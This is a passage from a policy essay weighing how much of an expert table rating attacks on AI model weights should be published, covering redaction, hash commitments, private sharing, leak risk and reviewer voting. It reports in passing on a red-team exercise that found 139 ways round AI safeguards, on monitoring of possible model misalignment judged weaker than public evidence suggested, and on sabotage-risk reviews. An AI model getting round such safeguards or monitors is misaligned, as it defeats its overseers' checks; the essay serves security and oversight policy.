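Someone who initially thought the paper was equally likely to have doubled the rate of attacks or had no effect should still, after 12 years without an attack, see a 40 percent chance that it doubled the rate. A tenfold increase, however, looks very unlikely. The lack of attacks is therefore decent evidence that the paper didn't enable almost anyone to carry one out, but weak evidence against a moderate increase in risk. Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation counts any deliberate poisoning of food, and attacks on the milk supply should be rarer.

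The problem is worse for weight theft. In the earlier example, publication raised expected thefts from 2.0 to 2.2 a year if defenders did nothing. The number of thefts would also vary by chance each year. Even someone who knew the original rate exactly would need about 200 years of complete records before a difference that small reached two standard deviations, the usual standard for telling a real effect from luck. Thefts are also easier to miss than a mass poisoning, because a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place. If victims noticed only half the thefts, detecting the difference would take 400 years.

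The absence of attacks after an assessment is published can also have several causes. The information may have been harmless, or defenders may have used it to close the gap, in which case publication helped. Perhaps nobody wanted to carry out the attack, or somebody tried and failed unnoticed. Leitenberg's criticism of the milk paper suggests another possibility, that the attack was never as easy as the assessment claimed. Supporters of secrecy have the same difficulty explaining why an attack hasn't happened. If terrorists have never overrun an American nuclear plant, that could be because the details are secret, because the guards are good or because few terrorists wanted to try.

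Lists of known attacks aren't always reliable either. Leitenberg checked a respected research centre's chronology of 18 supposed chemical and biological attacks on crops and livestock between 1915 and 2000. He concluded that 11 or 12 weren't attacks of that kind, including three false allegations and three bluffs. Counting entries before and after a publication could easily have shown an effect that didn't exist, and undetected attacks could hide a real one.

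Captured documents can provide better evidence than a count of attacks because they can show what an attacker had read, as al-Qaeda's did, but they turn up rarely and late. A controlled test would be quicker. An AI company could hire two similar teams of security testers, give RAND's table to only one, and compare how soon each found a workable attack. Repeated with enough teams, this would measure how much the table improves an attacker's choices, though it couldn't show whether the table makes more people want to attack.

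## How much can be withheld without losing the benefit?

RAND had options between printing all 190 ratings and printing none. It could have left out some rows or some classes of attacker, used a coarser scale, cut the real examples, waited a year, or sent the ratings only to selected readers. Each option would have kept some information from thieves, but most would also have made it harder for others to check a company's security.

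### One row in four versions

The table below shows RAND's row for bribery as printed and in three other forms, to illustrate what different kinds of release would hide. The category average is for a hypothetical category, "attacks through employees", that combines bribery with candidate placement, which RAND rated 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5.

| Version | What the public sees, from OC1 to OC5 | What a policymaker can still check | What an attacker no longer sees |
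|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Why protection starts at SL3, and whether a different threshold would move it | Nothing is hidden |
| Feasible or not | No, no, yes, yes, yes | Why protection starts at SL3 | How good the chances are |
| Category average | 1, 1, 2.5, 3.5, 5 | Roughly which attackers can work through employees | That bribery is easier than planting an employee |
| Restricted annex | The name of the route | Nothing, without access to the annex | All the ratings |

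With the full scores, a policymaker can see that protection against bribery would still start at SL3 if a regulator tolerated a 60 percent chance of a bribe succeeding, because syndicates are rated 4 for this attack.

The yes-or-no version keeps much of the benefit. RAND's rule for matching defences to levels depends only on whether a rating is above 1, so a policymaker can still work out where protection should start. Anyone who has the published lists of defences can already guess most of the answers, so publishing them tells attackers little. But this version hides the difference between a 2 and a 5, which keeps a security team deciding what to pay for first, as well as a syndicate, from seeing how likely bribery is to work. A "no" is also even easier than a 1 to mistake for a guarantee that an attack will fail.

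The category average hides the comparison that a syndicate would most like to see, since bribery and candidate placement (planting an employee) both appear as 2.5. But it also misleads defenders. Under RAND's rule, a company would need protection against both at SL3, although the experts' ratings put candidate placement at SL4. The individual ratings are also easy to work out from the average. The two ratings for syndicates (OC3) must add up to 5, and the lists of defences suggest that candidate placement scores 1, which leaves 4 for bribery. With ten routes in a category, the individual ratings would be much harder to work out, but the average would be of little use to a security team.

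A restricted annex gives company security teams and vetted officials the whole row. An official can use the row to question a company in private, but can't show a legislature or a journalist why protection should start at SL3. Independent researchers, who might have spotted a mistake, can't examine the ratings.

### Coarser scales and missing columns

The earlier test of how well a column sorts attacks checked whether two routes picked at random had different ratings. The same test can also measure how much a coarser scale would hide. The middle column below groups the ratings into three bands: 1, 2–3, and 4–5.

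| Class | Full scale | Three bands | Feasible or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| OC2 | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| OC3 | 78% | 67% | 37% |
| OC4 | 78% | 54% | 5% |
| OC5 | 65% | 37% | 0% |

Yes-or-no answers would hide more than half of these differences from a syndicate and nearly all of them from a state. They would hide very little from amateurs, who had little to gain from the ratings anyway. Defenders would also lose the most information about syndicates and states. A company preparing for OC4 attackers would see "yes" on 37 of the 38 routes, which would not help it set priorities. Three bands are a reasonable compromise for a company worried about syndicates, because it could still pick out the syndicates' 13 best routes, although the syndicates could too.

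Publishing more detail would sometimes help defenders. If RAND split its lowest band, as the British risk register does for unlikely events, a company facing a hundred attempts could tell whether each had a 1 percent or a 15 percent chance of succeeding. Most attackers would learn only which of their worst options were hopeless, but an attacker who could easily make a great many attempts would find the distinction useful too.

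RAND could also leave out whole columns. Syndicates (OC3) probably have the most to learn from the ratings, so their column is the obvious one to drop. But ratings should never fall from left to right, so readers could infer some of the missing ratings from the neighbouring columns. Social engineering scores 4 for OC2 and 5 for OC4, so its OC3 rating has to be 4 or 5. Bribery scores 1 and 4 in those columns, so its OC3 rating could be anything from 1 to 4. Dropping the column would hide the rating for bribery, the less familiar attack, better than the rating for social engineering, but outsiders would lose the evidence for SL3, the level at which 14 routes first need a defence.

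Dropping the two state columns instead would remove the least reliable ratings, but outsiders could then no longer check the reasons for SL4 and SL5. If the leading developers really are near SL3, outsiders would lose that check just as those developers have to decide whether to pay for more security.

Examples are easier to cut because the ratings don't depend on them. A report can omit the price of a hacking device, but a case such as the Myanmar army's seizure of data centres is worth keeping because describing it doesn't help anyone repeat it. The few rows that RAND based on confidential testimony could go in a restricted annex that security teams could still read.

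Another option is to give companies the ratings six months before everyone else, so they can start work before attackers can react. Publication would then add less, because the companies would already have made many of the improvements. But it would still help developers who hadn't been briefed, and let outsiders press the briefed companies to act. A delay also suits ordinary digital defences better than shielded rooms and staff vetting, which can take years, leaving the ratings badly out of date by the time they were ready.

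### Announcing a finding before giving the details

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the disclosure deadline (Willis, 2025). The team withholds technical details, attack code and anything else it believes would materially help someone find the flaw. The notices were meant to help companies that build products from other companies' code. These companies often don't know that a fix is coming, and a notice gives them a reason to ask about it.

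Willis says these notices won't help attackers, which is convincing for any single notice, but the full list reveals more. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, 30 of them in Apple's image-handling software. The list shows attackers where a skilled team has recently had a lot of success, though experienced attackers probably already knew that image software was a good place to look.

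The list also puts pressure on vendors. It includes six flaws that were still unfixed after the deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Bruce Schneier had argued in 2004 that secrecy about vulnerabilities doesn't help, but he had mixed feelings about the new policy in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

A similar notice could work for feasibility ratings if it gave totals without naming the routes. RAND could have announced that its experts gave syndicates a better than 60 percent chance on 13 of 38 routes into an average company. A minister could use that figure to ask whether SL2 is good enough, but a thief would still not know which 13 to try. The notice could also state who has the full ratings and when the public will get them. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic secrets had no such notice, so readers can't tell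 whether RAND withheld the scores on purpose.

### Proving later what the ratings were

Someone who keeps ratings secret could change them after a theft and claim to have been right all along. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. RAND could publish the hash of its ratings now and the ratings themselves in three years, and anyone could then check that the ratings produce the same hash.

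Anthropic used this method in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the general-purpose model behind Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they could describe very few of the potential flaws the model had found, because vendors had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them. For some of the others, including flaws in web browsers, operating systems and cryptography software, they published fingerprints of the withheld documents, made with the hash function SHA-3. They promised to replace each fingerprint with its document after giving the vendor time to respond, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.

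They also admitted that a fingerprint doesn't prove what is in a file, which could be empty. Until they release the documents, readers have to take their word for what the files contain.

There are only 126 ways to fill a row with five ratings from 1 to 5 that never fall from one to the next. If RAND published a separate fingerprint for each row, an attacker could compute the fingerprints of all 126 and see which one matched. To prevent this, RAND would have to add a long random string to each row before computing its fingerprint, then reveal the string along with the ratings. It would also have to publish only one fingerprint for each row, because a dishonest forecaster could commit to several versions and later reveal only the most flattering one.

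A commitment would let people check old ratings against later thefts without giving thieves current guidance. RAND's experts have never been tested that way. But a commitment doesn't help a company that has to choose its defences this year.

### Sharing in private

The companies most at risk already have a way to share warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Feasibility ratings would fit easily into this exchange, but the agreement does not extend to developers outside the Forum or to the public.

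Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that private exchange between AI companies can replace publication. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors, and that they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. People have tried a private programme for sharing evidence between AI companies, and it proved very difficult. Cotra was writing mainly about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Ratings for an imaginary average company should be easier to share, because no company has to admit to a weakness of its own. But companies should then discuss how their own defences compare with the ratings, and that discussion would run into the problem Cotra describes.

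Governments can go further and classify an assessment. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave American agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

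This process measures what AI models can do to other people's computers, not how feasible attacks on AI companies are. But the government could rate those attacks in the same way. Its big advantage over RAND would be that officials with access to intelligence could check the testimony about secret attacks that RAND had to take on trust.

The phrase "as appropriate" is vague. Researchers at IAPS, an American institute for AI policy, point out that the order doesn't specify which factors will decide whether a model is covered, or how many of them the public will see. Anyone disputing a model's designation would have to argue against criteria they haven't read. Britain's risk register and the American rules for nuclear plants partly avoid this problem by publishing an outline and keeping the details secret.

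### Rules for redaction

Several laws and codes now require developers to publish safety documents but let them redact parts. The rules in California, New York and the European Union allow redactions for similar reasons but differ in who can see the full text.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Developers may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

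New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a comparable list of reasons for redaction. That version also entitled the state's attorney general and homeland security division to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, generally without redactions. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

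California's requirement to describe each redaction would be a good rule for feasibility ratings, and it has almost no downside. An author who wrote "we have withheld the scores for syndicates because criminals could use them" would tell readers what was missing without helping criminals.

METR has developed a similar practice for its reviews of AI companies. The pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the terms allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Redaction didn't stop METR from disagreeing with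 Anthropic. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What secrecy costs

A statement about redactions tells readers how much they are missing, but it can't replace the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders would therefore have liked to interpret it themselves, but they can't.

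Cotra makes the same point about evaluators in general. Readers can trust a good evaluator not to lie, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If an evaluator gives only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. This argument applies even more strongly to RAND's ratings because they consist entirely of expert judgment. A reader who sees only that protection against bribery starts at SL3 can't tell whether the experts gave syndicates a 2 or a 5.

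Withholding material can also hide weak security. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples missing from the public version.

Developers often withhold safety information for reasons other than stopping attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping such information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research, it said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, since a race between developers has its own dangers. But readers tend to assume that a redaction protects the public. An author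 who withholds feasibility ratings should therefore say why, because readers can't tell from the redaction alone whether it is meant to hinder attackers or to avoid embarrassing the author's partners.

Organizations may also withhold findings for political reasons. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers tested several AI systems in October 2024 in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. The institute never published the report, and people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The institute and its parent department declined to comment. By this account, the report wasn't withheld to keep details from attackers,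 though it might well have contained some worth hiding, and other developers lost the chance to learn from it.

Outside reviewers can check whether a company is using redactions to hide bad news. When Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models, it showed its reviewers both the full and the redacted versions. METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance. The public still can't check the full reasoning, but even one trusted reviewer's judgment gives it better evidence than the company's word alone.

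Restricted copies also leak. Suppose an annex goes to 30 people, and each has a 1 percent chance each year of losing it, selling it or having it stolen. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. With 100 readers, it is 63 percent. A leak could be worse than open publication, because thieves would have the ratings while small developers and independent researchers still would not.

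Organisations that hold secrets for AI companies are targets themselves. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its staff may see (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards (METR, 2026).

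A restricted annex is likely to keep ratings from a gang that isn't looking for them. It is much less likely to keep them from a leading intelligence agency, but such an agency has the least to learn from them. A less experienced state is a harder case because it could both steal the annex and use it.

### Who should decide

RAND decided on its own what to publish in 2024, and any other institution with enough expert contacts could do the same. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment, the action will happen too often, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. This can happen even if everyone is careful and well-meaning, and the problem gets worse as the number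 of people grows.

Suppose publishing a set of ratings would do one unit of net harm. Several institutions each estimate the effect, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. An institution that has the ratings then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good, and publishing them. The chance that at least one institution makes this mistake is 40 percent if three have the ratings, 58 percent if five do and 82 percent if ten do.

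Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The institutions can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can leave the decision to a vote or to a body they all accept. An institution that has to decide alone can set a higher standard for publishing, because its decision makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence that publication is a bad idea. This last remedy needs some care with feasibility ratings. If other institutions have not published any, they may have thought it dangerous, or they may not have done the research, such as a year of interviews with 32 experts.

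Giving every reviewer a veto creates the reverse problem, in which one reviewer's mistake can block a useful publication. If publication would do one unit of good and any of five reviewers can stop it, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will wrongly do so. The rule for combining their opinions therefore matters a great deal.

| Rule for five reviewers | Chance that a harmful publication goes ahead | Chance that a useful publication is blocked |
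|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Four must agree to publish | 0.3% | 18% |
| Any one can block | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote does far better than either extreme, though the figures overstate how well it works. Real reviewers read the same reports and talk to the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes. There is also a case for requiring four votes out of five to publish, because reviewers can release withheld ratings next year but can't recall published ones. That rule makes sense only if someone does look again next year, since otherwise the ratings stay withheld permanently.

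Reviewers could also vote on parts of the table separately. They could agree to publish the yes-or-no answers at once and debate only the finer ratings, or approve every row except those that rest on secret testimony. A cautious reviewer would then have less reason to block the entire report.

The choice of reviewers matters as much as the rule. AI companies know best which details would help a thief, so they should see a draft. But they also have the most to lose from a table that makes their security look poor, so no one company should decide alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It did neither, but its critics had to rely on its restraint. A panel for feasibility ratings could include a company's head of security, a government specialist on the attackers, a researcher who wants the ratings for public use, and people with no stake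 in the result. The government specialist could warn the others that a row was dangerous without explaining why, but they would have to decide how far to trust a warning they couldn't check.
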